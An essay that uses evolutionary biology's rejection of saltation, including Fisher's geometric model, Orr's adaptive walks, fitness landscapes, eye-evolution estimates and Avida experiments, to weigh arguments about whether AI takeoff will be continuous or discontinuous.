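# Does evolutionary biology's rejection of saltation bear on discontinuous AI takeoff?

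## What saltation and discontinuous takeoff mean

In evolutionary biology, saltation is a large heritable change in form within one or a few generations. Its advocates proposed that new species or complex traits such as wings and jaws originated this way. During the first half of the twentieth century, most biologists abandoned this idea for gradualism, the view that complex adaptations build up through many small heritable changes. AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest influence to far exceeding human abilities. Forecasters disagree about whether it will be discontinuous, meaning that one advance lifts capability far above the level expected from past progress. Both sides cite evolution, but few forecasters mention saltation by name, so readers mostly have to reconstruct how biologists' rejection of saltation would support a forecast about AI.

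The distinction matters in practice largely because it affects whether people will get warning from weaker systems before very powerful ones exist. If AI improves in small steps, people will live with somewhat dangerous systems before they face extremely dangerous ones, and can learn from the failures. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes continuous takeoff as the claim that serious problems will appear before progress becomes extremely fast. Such warning would not guarantee safety, because the early problems might themselves threaten human survival. A large jump would remove the chance to learn from weaker systems. It would also make it easier for one party to gain a decisive lead over everyone else, or for the outcome to depend on a single deployment, according to *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an analysis by the research group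 AI Impacts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

### How selection and training change a design

A mutation is a change in an organism's hereditary material, and it can arise whether or not it helps the organism. Fitness is an organism's expected success in leaving offspring. Natural selection is the process by which fitter heritable variants become more common because their carriers leave more offspring. A variant reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it. Many helpful mutations never reach fixation because they disappear by chance while only a few individuals carry them.

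A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large modern network has billions of them. Training requires a measure of error, such as how badly the network predicts the next word of a text. Gradient descent calculates which combined change to all the parameters would reduce the error fastest, moves them slightly in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. Mutation involves no such calculation. Both processes still build on whatever design they already have, which makes the comparison tempting.

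### The dispute over jumps in biology

Naturalists had considered evolutionary jumps before Darwin. Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire suggested in 1822 that a monstrous birth could found a new species. Charles Darwin argued the opposite in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). He wrote that selection accumulates slight variations, so it can move only by "very short and slow steps" (Darwin Online). He thought this explained the old maxim *natura non facit saltum* ("nature does not make a leap"). He later softened his language, from "she can never take a leap" in 1859 to ruling out only a "great and sudden leap" by the 1872 edition (Darwin Online).

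The zoologist Thomas Henry Huxley objected in a letter to Darwin on 23 November 1859, the day before the book went on sale. He admired the book and said he was ready to go to the stake for parts of it. But he thought Darwin had taken on "an unnecessary difficulty" by adopting the maxim so unreservedly, since he believed that nature "does make small jumps". Huxley thought natural selection could also act on larger variations, so a biologist could accept Darwin's mechanism without accepting his limit on the size of a step.

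Breeders knew of "sports", rare individuals that differed sharply from their parents. Darwin had dismissed these as playing no part in natural evolution, but Cooper (2024), in *The case against simplistic genetic explanations of evolution*, recounts how his cousin Francis Galton made them central. Galton thought evolution went by jerks, with selection favouring one successful sport after another. In 1894 William Bateson published a long catalogue of discontinuous variation and traced the gaps between species to gaps in the variation itself. The quarrel grew so bitter that in 1895 the journal *Nature* refused to print any more rebuttals. In 1901 the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries reported that his evening primroses had produced distinct new forms in a single generation, and that these bred true. He called these changes mutations, a word that now covers hereditary changes of any size. In his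 theory, a new species could arise without a long period of selection, and the parent species carried on unchanged beside it.

Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance, which biologists rediscovered in 1900, at first seemed to support saltation. Mendel's peas were either smooth or wrinkled, with nothing in between, and if heredity came in discrete units, evolution might too. Over the next two decades, geneticists showed that many discrete units can add up to smooth variation. Herman Nilsson-Ehle found in 1908 that three hereditary factors influenced the redness of a wheat grain. Each such factor can occur in three combinations, so ten of them yield 3¹⁰, or 59,049, hereditary types, enough to look like a continuum. Ronald Fisher's 1918 paper gave the general mathematics, using human height as its example. In the same year, Hermann Muller explained how the primroses' sudden new forms could arise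 without new mutations, through rare reshufflings of chromosomes that exposed traits the plants already carried.

The settlement that followed is called the modern synthesis. Ernst Mayr, one of its architects, described it as having two stages in a 1997 interview, *The two evolutionary syntheses*. Between about 1916 and 1932, geneticists gave up saltation for small mutations and gradual change. Between 1937 and 1947, they joined the naturalists who studied species and large-scale evolution. Mayr also said that the early Mendelians had not accepted natural selection. Stoltzfus (2017), in *Why we don't want another "Synthesis"*, calls that picture a caricature and cites the historian Jean Gayon, who credits the Mendelians with developing the modern concept of selection. Mayr was describing his own side's victory, and Stoltzfus is a critic of the synthesis, so neither is neutral, but the correction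 looks sound. If the Mendelians accepted selection, their disagreement with the synthesis was over whether a single mutation could start a new form and set its direction, or whether it only added to a stock of small variations that selection then shaped.

The geneticist Richard Goldschmidt reopened the question in 1940. He accepted that small mutations produce variety within a species, but argued that major new groups began with "large initial macromutations" that altered the early embryo and produced the group's basic features all at once, and that later evolution refined them. The article *Typological thinking* quotes this passage along with a diagnosis by the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, who thought saltationists had confused classification with history. A taxonomist who defines each group by a distinguishing character will easily suppose that the character, and hence the group,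 appeared in one step.

Goldschmidt used the term "hopeful monsters" for mutants with a profoundly altered form and some chance of founding a new lineage. Biologists of his day rejected the proposal, as the National Center for Science Education notes in *Hopeful Monsters*, and the idea still has a poor reputation. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne, in *Hopeless Monsters*, describes it as wrong but resilient. Theißen (2006) defends it in *The proper place of hopeful monsters in evolutionary biology*, arguing that such mutants played an important role in the origin of some body plans, perhaps more often in plants than in animals. But he concedes that biologists know almost nothing about how these mutants fare in natural populations, which they would need to know to tell which ones could found new lineages.

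Darwin's gradualism concerns the size of evolutionary steps. *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)* points out that biologists have used the word "gradualism" in two quite different senses, and that Darwin's has little to do with speed. Small steps can follow one another quickly or slowly, so his gradualism is compatible with punctuated equilibrium, a later theory that most species change in brief bursts.

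### Measuring a discontinuous takeoff

"Takeoff" is a loose term, and the usual labels for it describe how long it lasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Duration alone does not show whether there was a jump, so forecasters have looked for more precise tests.

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by extending the earlier trend in some record of performance and calculating how many years of progress at that rate would have matched the improvement from a single advance. On one long-running ranking of chess programs, the jump in 2007 equals a bit over five years of progress.

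How many years of progress a jump represents depends on how one extends the earlier trend, and AI Impacts says it uses judgment. Suppose a score runs 10, 20, 40, 80 in successive years and a new system then raises it to 320. That jump is two years of progress if one extends the annual doubling, but six if one extends the latest gain of 40 points a year. The measure also breaks down for anything that starts from zero. The first scooter of a new brand, for example, represents infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters. AI Impacts sets these cases aside, even though AGI might bring abilities with no earlier record. It argues that an important new ability would also show up as a jump in some broader and older quantity, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. This seems right for economic abilities but is less reassuring about an ability that nobody has put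 to use yet.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world economic output. Takeoff counts as slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy has grown in recent decades, so even a slow takeoff would be startling.

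Past economic growth gives a rough check on how demanding the test is. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same four-to-one ratio to estimates of world output since prehistory and found two periods that failed the test. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, apparently with no earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. The estimates for these periods are few and thousands of years apart, so they can hardly show whether a transition was smooth.

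A more basic weakness of the test, for anyone interested in warning, is that output can lag behind capability. A laboratory could build a very powerful system before it generated any revenue. The test also does not detect jumps as such. If output is inversely proportional to the time remaining before some date, then starting eight years before that date, it doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, and so on without limit. This growth counts as slow, although output theoretically becomes infinite within those eight years. A curve that steepens more sharply can fail the test even if it is smooth throughout.

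*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses another definition, which counts growth as continuous if it follows a single trend, however fast, and as discontinuous if it switches to a new mode of growth. The switch may appear as a jump in capability or in its rate of change. The industrial revolution can count as continuous under this definition if it was part of one long accelerating curve, even though it looks sudden on a scale of millennia.

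### Three things that people call sudden

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "sudden", which can mean a large change in design in one step, a fast series of small changes, or a small change with a large effect. These often occur together, but they don't have to.

A large change in design can have a modest effect. A plant seedling sometimes inherits a doubled set of chromosomes, which alters its whole genome in one generation. This can prevent the plant from breeding successfully with its parents' kind, yet it may look much like them. Likewise, replacing a network architecture with a very different one is a large change in design, even if the new network scores about the same as the old.

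Small changes can add up quickly. In 1906 the geneticist William Castle began breeding rats, selecting some groups for a larger dark stripe along the back and others for a smaller one. After five generations the stripes were well outside the range he had started with, though no rat had to differ sharply from its parents. Stoltzfus explains that this kind of selection can produce new types without any new mutation, because sexual reproduction keeps bringing together variants that each have a small effect in the same direction. Forecasters imagine a comparable process when they picture AI improving AI. AI Impacts notes that such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the one before, though it could feel like one to the people watching.

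The genetics of limbs offers a clear example of a small change with a large effect. Mice have a stretch of DNA that switches on a gene needed for limbs to grow. When researchers replaced it with the snake version, the mice were born with severely truncated legs. Cooper warns against inferring from this experiment how snakes lost their limbs. Once the ancestors of snakes had little use for limbs, selection no longer preserved the DNA that built them, so the damage to this stretch may be a result of limb loss rather than its cause. She compares it to a car that sits for years after its transmission fails, until a passer-by sees four flat tyres and blames those. Fossils and embryos suggest that snakes' limbs shrank in stages. The experiment shows only that a small change to a design can have a drastic effect.

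Biologists' rejection of saltation bears most directly on large changes in design. It does not contradict a forecast that AI will advance rapidly through many small improvements. Nor, without further argument, does it contradict a forecast that a modest change in training will unlock a major ability. The three scenarios also differ in how much warning people might get. If a single redesign produces a far more capable system, there may be no intermediate system to learn from. A rapid series of small improvements produces intermediate systems, but there may be too little time to study them and respond. If a small change has a large effect, the earlier systems may have existed for years and seemed harmless.

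## Why large mutations rarely help

The main mathematical argument against large mutations comes from the geneticist Ronald Fisher, in *Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, a chapter of his 1930 book *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*. He began from the fact that an organism has to suit its surroundings in many respects at once. A random change that improves the fit in one respect will usually worsen it in others, and as the change gets larger, the damage grows faster than the benefit.

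He compared an organism to a microscope that someone has already focused. Suppose every lens shifts, and the glass changes in curvature and polish. Changes much smaller than the finest adjustment the microscope's maker would attempt are about as likely to sharpen the image as to blur it, but large changes will almost certainly blur it.

### Fisher's geometric model

Fisher turned this intuition into a geometric model. He described an organism by n numerical traits, such as the curvature of a lens or the length of a bone, which make it a point in n-dimensional space. The optimum, the combination of traits best suited to the surroundings, is another point at a distance d from the organism. Fitness depends only on d and rises as d shrinks. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction.

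With two traits, the organism can be drawn as a point on a circle of radius d centred on the optimum. A mutation is a step from that point, which helps if it lands inside the circle and does harm if it lands outside. A very short step has a nearly even chance of landing inside, because at that scale the edge of the circle is almost a straight line, with half of all directions on either side. A step longer than the circle's diameter, 2d, can't land inside.

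The same reasoning works for any number of traits. Let θ be the angle between the mutation's direction and the straight line to the optimum. By the law of cosines,

new distance² = d² + r² − 2dr cos θ

The mutation helps if this is less than d², which requires cos θ to exceed r/2d.

How often a random direction meets that condition depends on n. The value of cos θ is 1 for a step straight towards the optimum, 0 for a step at right angles to it and −1 for a step directly away. Only one of the n dimensions leads straight to the optimum, so the more traits there are, the more nearly sideways a typical random step will be. For large n, cos θ follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The chance that a mutation helps is therefore about

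1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, give an equivalent formula in this notation. (Fisher's own d was the diameter of the sphere, twice the distance used here.)

In an organism with 100 traits (n = 100), if a mutation is a tenth as long as the distance to the optimum (r = 0.1d), then r√n / 2d is 0.5 and about 31 per cent of such mutations help. At r = 0.5d, the value is 2.5 and only 0.6 per cent help. At r = d, the value is 5 and fewer than one in a million help. The chance falls this fast because the organism has so many traits. With only three traits, mutations of the same sizes would help 47.5, 37.5 and 25 per cent of the time.

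With 100 traits, a random mutation typically moves the organism only about a tenth of the mutation's length along the line to the optimum, either forwards or backwards. Nearly all of the movement is sideways, which always takes the organism further away. By Pythagoras's theorem, if the mutation has length r and the optimum is at distance d, the sideways movement adds roughly r²/2d to that distance. Doubling a mutation's length therefore doubles its typical movement along the line but roughly quadruples the distance added by sideways movement. For a mutation of length 0.1d, the typical movement along the line is about 0.01d and sideways movement adds about 0.005d, so a typical mutation in the forward direction still brings the organism closer to the optimum. At length 0.5d, the typical movement along the line is 0.05d but sideways movement adds about 0.12d, so even a typical mutation in the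 forward direction leaves the organism further away.

Fisher expressed the result in terms of a standard size of change, 2d/√n in the notation used here, or 0.2d for 100 traits. Mutations of that size help nearly one time in six. He also imagined two opposite kinds of selection, one that accumulated every helpful change and one that accumulated every harmful change. Selection for harmful changes would be 13 times as effective as selection for helpful ones at the standard size, and 236 times as effective at twice that size.

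### What the model takes for granted

These odds hold only if mutations point in random directions. A step aimed straight at the optimum would help at any length below 2d, so someone who knew the direction could take long steps safely, but mutations are not guided by where the optimum lies.

Fisher's argument also assumes that organisms have many traits and that mutations disturb many of them at once. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* notes that in his model the traits are independent and a single mutation can change all of them. It also notes that Fisher left out how often mutations of each size occur. Real mutations may affect fewer traits. If an organism is poorly adapted in only three traits, and a mutation changes only those three, the mutation's chance of helping is the same as if the organism had only three traits.

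The argument also holds only if the organism is already close to an optimum. The formula depends on r divided by d, so the same mutation can be large for a well-adapted organism and small for a badly adapted one. With 100 traits, a mutation one unit long has a 31 per cent chance of helping an organism ten units from its optimum, but only a 0.6 per cent chance at two units. Fisher thought most organisms were close to their optimum. He cited as evidence the large mutations that geneticists had observed, which he believed were all "either definitely pathological (most often lethal)" or probably harmful in the wild.

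*Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* describes an evolution experiment with bacteria descended from six founders, whose machinery for making proteins ranged from sound to badly impaired. Populations from the three most impaired founders acquired 27 mutations specific to that machinery, while populations from the other three acquired none. This fits Fisher's model, in which distance from the optimum matters, but it shows only that badly adapted organisms have more ways to improve, not that they improve in larger steps.

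### Kimura's and Orr's corrections

Fisher concluded that adaptation must consist of very small mutations, since these have the best chance of helping. In 1983 the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that Fisher had ignored how often helpful mutations disappear by chance while they are still rare. The less a mutation helps, the more likely it is to be lost this way. In a large population, a new mutation that gives its carriers a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading to the whole population, and one that gives a 0.1 per cent advantage has about a 0.2 per cent chance.

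A simplified version of Kimura's calculation multiplies the chance that a mutation helps by its size. This assumes that mutations of every size arise equally often and that a helpful mutation's chance of fixation rises in proportion to its size. For 100 traits, the contribution peaks at about 0.15d:

| Size of mutation | Chance that it helps | Contribution to adaptation (peak = 100) |
|---|---|---|
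| 0.01d | 48% | 14 |
| 0.1d | 31% | 91 |
| 0.15d | 23% | 100 |
| 0.5d | 0.6% | 9 |
| d | about 1 in 3.5 million | less than 0.001 |

Kimura's correction rules out the smallest mutations as the main source of adaptation and favours those of intermediate size. It makes the largest mutations only slightly more likely to contribute, because a mutation as large as the distance to the optimum almost never helps, even though it would be very likely to spread if it did.

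Kimura considered a single step, but a population away from an optimum usually takes several. Orr (1999), in *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*, studied the sizes of all the mutations that reach fixation along the way. When the population is far from the optimum, fairly large mutations can help. Each mutation that fixes brings the population closer and shrinks the range of sizes that can still help, so later steps tend to be smaller. Overall, the sizes follow a nearly exponential distribution, with a few large steps and many small ones. In any exponential distribution, the largest fifth of the values make up just over half of the total.

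Orr checked this with computer simulations of organisms with 25 traits. In one set, the average mutation was a tenth as long as the starting distance, and small mutations were more common than large ones. Orr collected more than 12,000 fixed mutations from between 200 and 500 walks, and their sizes followed a nearly exponential distribution whether the population had covered 75, 90 or 95 per cent of the distance. The pattern held under several other assumptions about how often each size of mutation arises, as long as the average mutation was small compared with the starting distance. On average, the largest mutation fixed during a walk was far larger than Fisher's argument had implied.

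Evidence from real populations supports this. In *The Properties of Adaptive Walks in Evolving Populations of Fungus*, Schoustra, Bataillon and colleagues (2009) inferred that a few mutations accounted for most of the adaptation they observed. Geneticists have also traced some adaptations in nature to genes of large effect.

Orr's simulations also had a stationary optimum. Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014), in *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, let it move gradually, as it might in a slowly changing climate. The sizes of the mutations that reached fixation then depended largely on how fast the optimum moved compared with how fast the population could adapt. This fits Fisher's model, because a population that keeps up with a slowly moving optimum stays close to it and has little use for large steps.

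Together these corrections undo much of Fisher's conclusion about very small steps. They also count against Darwin's "very short and slow steps" and leave room for the small jumps that Huxley wanted to allow. But the largest step in one of Orr's walks is large only relative to the distance to a nearby optimum, such as the one a population must reach when a new poison appears in its food. Goldschmidt's version of saltation needed a mutation that could produce the basic features of a whole new group, and nothing in Kimura's or Orr's work gives reason to think a random change on that scale is likely to help.

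### Peaks, valleys and the need to survive on the way

In Fisher's model there is only one optimum, and a population can always get closer to it. In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright described a harder case, in which many different combinations of genes work well but the combinations between them work badly. Biologists picture this as a fitness landscape, where each point is a possible design, nearby points are similar designs, and height is fitness, or how well a design does. Well-adapted designs are peaks and poor ones are valleys.

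In *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, Kauffman and Levin (1987) defined nearby designs precisely. Two genomes are neighbours if a single mutation turns one into the other. A genome of 100,000 DNA letters has 300,000 neighbours that differ by one substituted letter, since each letter has three alternatives. A local peak is a genome fitter than all its neighbours. Natural selection acting on single mutations is a form of local search, which finds improvements only among small modifications of the current design. Once it reaches a local peak, no single mutation can improve the genome further, even if a much higher peak exists elsewhere.

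Such traps can arise even when there is a single best set of traits. Suppose only one trait matters and its optimum lies 10 units away. Mutation A moves the organism 8 units toward the optimum and mutation B moves it 9, so A alone leaves it 2 units short and B alone leaves it 1 unit short. Both together overshoot by 7. An organism with A would be better off with B instead, but a single mutation can only add B or remove A, and either change would leave it farther from the optimum. Hwang and colleagues found that in Fisher's model, the number of local peaks grows exponentially with the number of mutations that can be combined.

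An engineer could take the machine apart and rebuild it with B, but a lineage can't, because every stage in its history has to be a living organism that leaves offspring in competition with its relatives. If the intermediate stage is less fit, selection tends to remove it before the next mutation arrives.

Both mutations could instead arrive at once, but this is extraordinarily unlikely. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* uses an effective population of 180 million for the gut bacterium *E. coli* and a mutation rate of two in ten billion. At those figures, a mutation at any given DNA position appears somewhere in the population about once every 28 generations, but mutations at two given positions appear together in the same new cell only about once every 140 billion generations.

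Yet valleys are not absolute barriers, and biologists know of several ways across:

- **Chance in small populations.** Selection is weaker compared with luck when there are few individuals, so a harmful variant can spread through a small, isolated group. Wright thought populations might reach higher peaks this way. *The inevitability of unconditionally deleterious substitutions during adaptation* (2013) goes further and argues that some harmful mutations will reach fixation in the ordinary course of adaptation.
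- **A second mutation in time.** A harmful mutation may survive in a few individuals just long enough for another mutation to turn it into an advantage.
- **A changing environment.** New conditions alter which designs do well, so a former valley may become a slope.
- **Larger rearrangements.** A chromosome inversion reverses a stretch of DNA and so changes many positions in one event. *Simulating short- and long-term evolutionary dynamics on rugged landscapes* (2021) reports that a helpful inversion could arise after a long wait and set off a burst of further improvements.

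Rugged landscapes are also less of an obstacle than they sound. The study of the bacterial landscape found many peaks, but populations could still navigate it by climbing one mutation at a time.

### How long jumps run out

Inversions might skip the valleys altogether by jumping far enough to land on another mountain. Kauffman and Levin worked out how well such jumps would go, comparing them to moving through the Alps. If you move one metre, your new altitude will be close to your old one, but if you move 50 kilometres, the two will be almost unrelated. Similarly, the fitness of a very different design is close to a random draw from the fitnesses of all the designs that exist.

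Suppose a population starts with a design better than half of all designs. Half of its long jumps are improvements, so the first success takes about two attempts. On average, that success lands halfway between the old rank and the top, in the best quarter of designs, where only one jump in four is an improvement. The next success brings the population into the best eighth, and the expected wait becomes eight attempts. The waiting time roughly doubles after every success, so the number of improvements grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Ten improvements take on the order of a thousand attempts, twenty a million, and thirty a billion. Testing many jumps in each generation gives the population a better start, but the waiting time still doubles from then on.

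Kauffman and Levin tested this on model networks of 50 or 100 genes, each switched on or off by two others. In each generation they rewired half the connections in all but one of the networks and kept the network that came closest to a target pattern of gene activity. The number of improvements closely followed the predicted curve. The jumps also achieved less in larger networks: after 100 generations, the best networks of 20 genes matched 88 per cent of the target on average, while those of 100 genes matched only 67 per cent. A random network would match about half. Complexity therefore made long jumps less effective, much as it does large mutations in Fisher's model.

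They ran further simulations on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. When each change swapped the positions of two cities, the route improved quickly but got stuck after about 60 improvements. Making two or three swaps at a time kept producing improvements for longer. Four swaps at a time improved the route more slowly than three, and complete reshuffles were slower still, probably because a large change discards the good route already found. Moderate steps did best, which resembles Kimura's result, although the two problems are quite different.

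Kauffman and Levin expected long jumps to dominate early on, because a badly adapted population has plenty to gain from distant designs, while nearby designs will be little better than its current one. After that, local climbing takes over until the population reaches a peak, where it stays until a rare jump lands on the side of a higher hill. They suggested that technology might follow the same course. Soon after someone built the first crude bicycle, it was easy to think of very different and better designs, but radical improvements became harder to find as the bicycle matured.

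Their argument assumes that a long jump lands somewhere essentially random. But some mutations change many DNA letters while keeping most of the organism's working arrangement, as when a cell copies a whole gene twice. Such a mutation is a long jump if measured in letters, but its result is much better than a random draw.

### Could small steps build an eye?

A case for gradualism has to show both that jumps rarely work and that small steps can produce complex organs in the time available. Darwin worried about the eye, which seems useless until its parts work together.

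Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, worked out a possible route from a flat patch of light-sensitive cells to an eye with a lens. The patch starts between a transparent protective layer and a layer of dark pigment. It sinks into a cup, which gives some information about where light is coming from. Then the opening narrows, which sharpens the image, and protein gradually concentrates in the transparent material to form a lens. At every point, a small change in shape or protein density improves the image the eye could form.

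They divided the route into 1,829 changes of 1 per cent each, which compounded amount to about an 80-million-fold increase. They then assumed weak selection and little variation, so that the relevant feature changed by only 0.005 per cent in each generation. At that rate, the whole transformation takes about 364,000 generations, which is a short time geologically for a small animal that breeds once a year.

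*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this was a calculation on paper, though people often call it a simulation. Nilsson and Pelger chose a sequence of improvements and estimated how quickly selection would carry a population along it, rather than simulating a population that mutated and seeing what happened. Nothing in the calculation, therefore, could have stopped the population halfway.

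Rhodes (2007) criticised the model on this point in an undergraduate physics thesis, *Approximating the Evolution Time of the Eye*. Rhodes used genetic algorithms, which are programs that improve designs through random variation and selection, to argue that Nilsson and Pelger had ignored local peaks where evolution might get stuck, and so had underestimated the time at least fivefold. Five times the original estimate is still only 1.8 million generations, so a fivefold error matters little to the main conclusion, although Rhodes thought the true factor was probably larger.

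A more serious limitation is how much the model leaves out. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* describes software for varying the model's assumptions. Its preliminary results support the original estimate, but it notes that the model may be limited because it covers only the eye's geometry. The starting patch already contains working light-sensitive cells, which need elaborate chemistry. Nilsson and Pelger also didn't model the nerves and brain an animal needs to use a sharper image. They assumed that a sharper image would always be an advantage, which may not be true for an animal that has little to look at or can't support the extra tissue.

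Because the model allows only small steps, it can't show that real eyes evolved without jumps. It does show that, at least for the shape of the eye, there is a continuous series of useful intermediates that selection could move along quickly. This answers the objection that an eye is useless until it is complete.

### Digital organisms and the value of half-measures

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used software called Avida to watch complex functions evolve by routes the researchers had not chosen in advance. Avida's organisms are small computer programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors that produce mutations, and compete for the processing time they need to reproduce. The researchers could record every mutation in a lineage, which no fossil record allows.

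Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions that could copy themselves but do nothing else. A program ran faster if it performed any of nine logical operations on strings of 32 binary digits. The simplest operations doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and gives a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. A program sped up only if it got all 32 digits right. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers managed to write by hand took 19 instructions.

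When all nine operations earned a reward, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The researchers then withdrew the rewards for each possible choice of one or two simpler operations, running ten populations under each arrangement. EQU still evolved in 124 of those 360 populations, and at least once under every arrangement, so no single simpler operation was essential. When they rewarded EQU alone, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though these populations produced an average of about 21 million distinct programs, compared with about 12 million in the populations with all the rewards.

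In the family tree of one successful population, EQU appeared at the 111th step that changed the program. Of those steps, 45 were helpful, 48 did not affect fitness and 18 were harmful. The first program with EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU. Yet 22 of those 35 also served simpler operations. Selection had kept much of the machinery for EQU because it was useful for something else.

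The last step was still sudden. In 19 of the 23 successful populations, the first program that could perform EQU differed by a single mutation from a parent that could not, and in the other four it differed by a double mutation. Someone who checked only whether programs could perform EQU would have seen no change for many generations and then a complete new ability, but reading the programs would have shown its parts accumulating.

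Some of these lineages also crossed fitness valleys. In the population described above, the mutation just before EQU knocked out one of the simplest operations and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever carried it in that form. The next mutation in the line produced EQU, and when the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, the program lost EQU. In three of the 23 populations, EQU depended on a mutation that had been harmful when it arose one step earlier.

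Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing rewards that made success likely. They replied that evolutionary theory requires simpler functions to be useful, and that their experiment showed what happens when those functions are not. This is a fair defense of the general principle, but it means that the experiment can't establish whether any particular organ had useful intermediates. Biologists have to investigate that separately for each organ. The 50 failures show that EQU is much harder to evolve without rewards for simpler functions, but they don't prove that it could never evolve that way.

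### The premises of the case against saltation

The case against saltation combines Fisher's argument about random changes with the argument that small steps can do the work instead. It rests on these premises:

1. Mutations arise without regard to what would help. If something pointed them towards an improvement, much larger ones could succeed.
2. A large mutation disturbs many traits that have to work together. The odds are far better for one that changes only the few traits that need changing.
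3. The organism is already well adapted. One that is far from any optimum can benefit from larger steps.
4. Every intermediate has to survive and reproduce in competition with existing forms. A lineage can't accept a long period of failure for the sake of a later success.
5. Similar designs usually perform similarly, while a very different design is close to a random draw. Small steps therefore build on earlier success, and long jumps mostly throw it away.
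6. A series of small changes leads to the complex trait, and enough of the intermediate stages are useful for selection to preserve the parts.
7. Populations have enough variation and enough generations to follow that series to the end.

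## Developmental constraints and the jumps biologists accept

Fisher's model treats an organism as a point that mutations can push equally far in any direction. But mutations affect the body through development, the process by which a fertilised egg grows into an adult, and some bodies are much easier to grow than others. In *Disentangling variational bias*, Cai, Melo and Des Marais describe mounting evidence against the even spread of variation that population geneticists often assume. Development rules out many changes that would be useful. It can also turn a tiny genetic change into a large, well-coordinated change in the body, which helps explain several of the jumps that biologists accept.

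### Which bodies can grow

The Catalan biologist Pere Alberch studied developmental constraints in the 1980s. *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas* (Nuño de la Rosa and Müller, 2024) describes one of his thought experiments, in which a population breeds at random for many generations under almost no selection. If development allowed every kind of change, the animals would fill most of the range of imaginable shapes. Alberch expected them instead to form a few clusters with gaps between them, because many different mutations produce the same few forms.

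In 1985 Alberch, the evolutionary theorist John Maynard Smith and several colleagues defined developmental constraints as "biases on the production of variant phenotypes, or limitations on phenotypic ..." that result from how the developmental system is built and works. (A phenotype is an organism's observable characteristics.) This became the standard definition. They had no doubt that constraints mattered in evolution, but urged "extreme caution" about using them to explain any particular trend. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller attribute this mixed message to disagreement among the coauthors.

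Alberch's best-known evidence came from amphibian feet. Frogs that lost a toe during evolution usually lost the first, on the inner side of the foot. Salamanders usually lost the fifth or fourth, on the outer side. Alberch and Emily Gale treated growing limb buds from both groups with a drug that stops cells dividing, so the feet had to form from fewer cells. The frogs mostly lost the first toe and the salamanders mostly lost the outer ones, as their relatives had in nature. In both groups, the toes that normally form last were lost first. A mutation that slows cell division and one that changes how cells migrate could therefore remove the same toe, if both left too few cells in the limb bud.

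Critics argued that in species that evolved to have fewer toes, embryos start to form the missing toe and then destroy it. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller reply that this doesn't explain the difference between frogs and salamanders, which seems fair. But the experiment shows only which toe is easiest to lose, not why having fewer toes was ever an advantage.

It is also hard to tell from living animals whether a form is missing because development can't produce it or because selection removed it. Rohner and Berger (2025), in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, found a way to separate the two. A fly's left and right wings share the same genes and surroundings, so differences between them come from small accidents of growth, which show how wing shape varies most readily. Rohner and Berger compared these differences in one species with the wings of 933 species,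 from 43 families that have been diverging for 185 million years. The features that varied most between a fly's two wings had also diverged most between families (correlation 0.87).

That is weaker evidence for constraint than it seems, because the wings have changed so little. Rohner and Berger estimate that they have diverged about 10,000 times less than they would have if mutations had accumulated by chance. Flies had enough variation to change far more, even in the features that vary least. Rohner and Berger suggest that selection may instead have shaped development, so that mutations now tend to alter wings in directions that selection has favoured. Biologists dispute whether selection can do this. Stansfield and Parsons (2024), in *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence*, likewise argue that development and selection influence each other.

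The word "bias" is also a problem because it implies a departure from some neutral standard. *The logic of monsters* points out that it is unclear what unbiased variation in bodies would look like, since an organism without development would have no body to vary. Fisher's evenly spread mutations are a convenient baseline for a calculation, but there is no reason to expect variation in nature to be even by default.

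### How a small mutation can make a whole toe

A change to a single DNA letter can give a cat extra toes, as it has in the cats at Ernest Hemingway's house in Florida. The letter lies in the same stretch of DNA that researchers replaced with the snake version in the mouse experiment. Changing it switches on a growth signal in a part of the paw where the signal is normally off. The mutation contains no instructions for building a toe, but the cells there respond to the signal much as they would elsewhere, and the result can be a complete toe with bones, joints and a claw.

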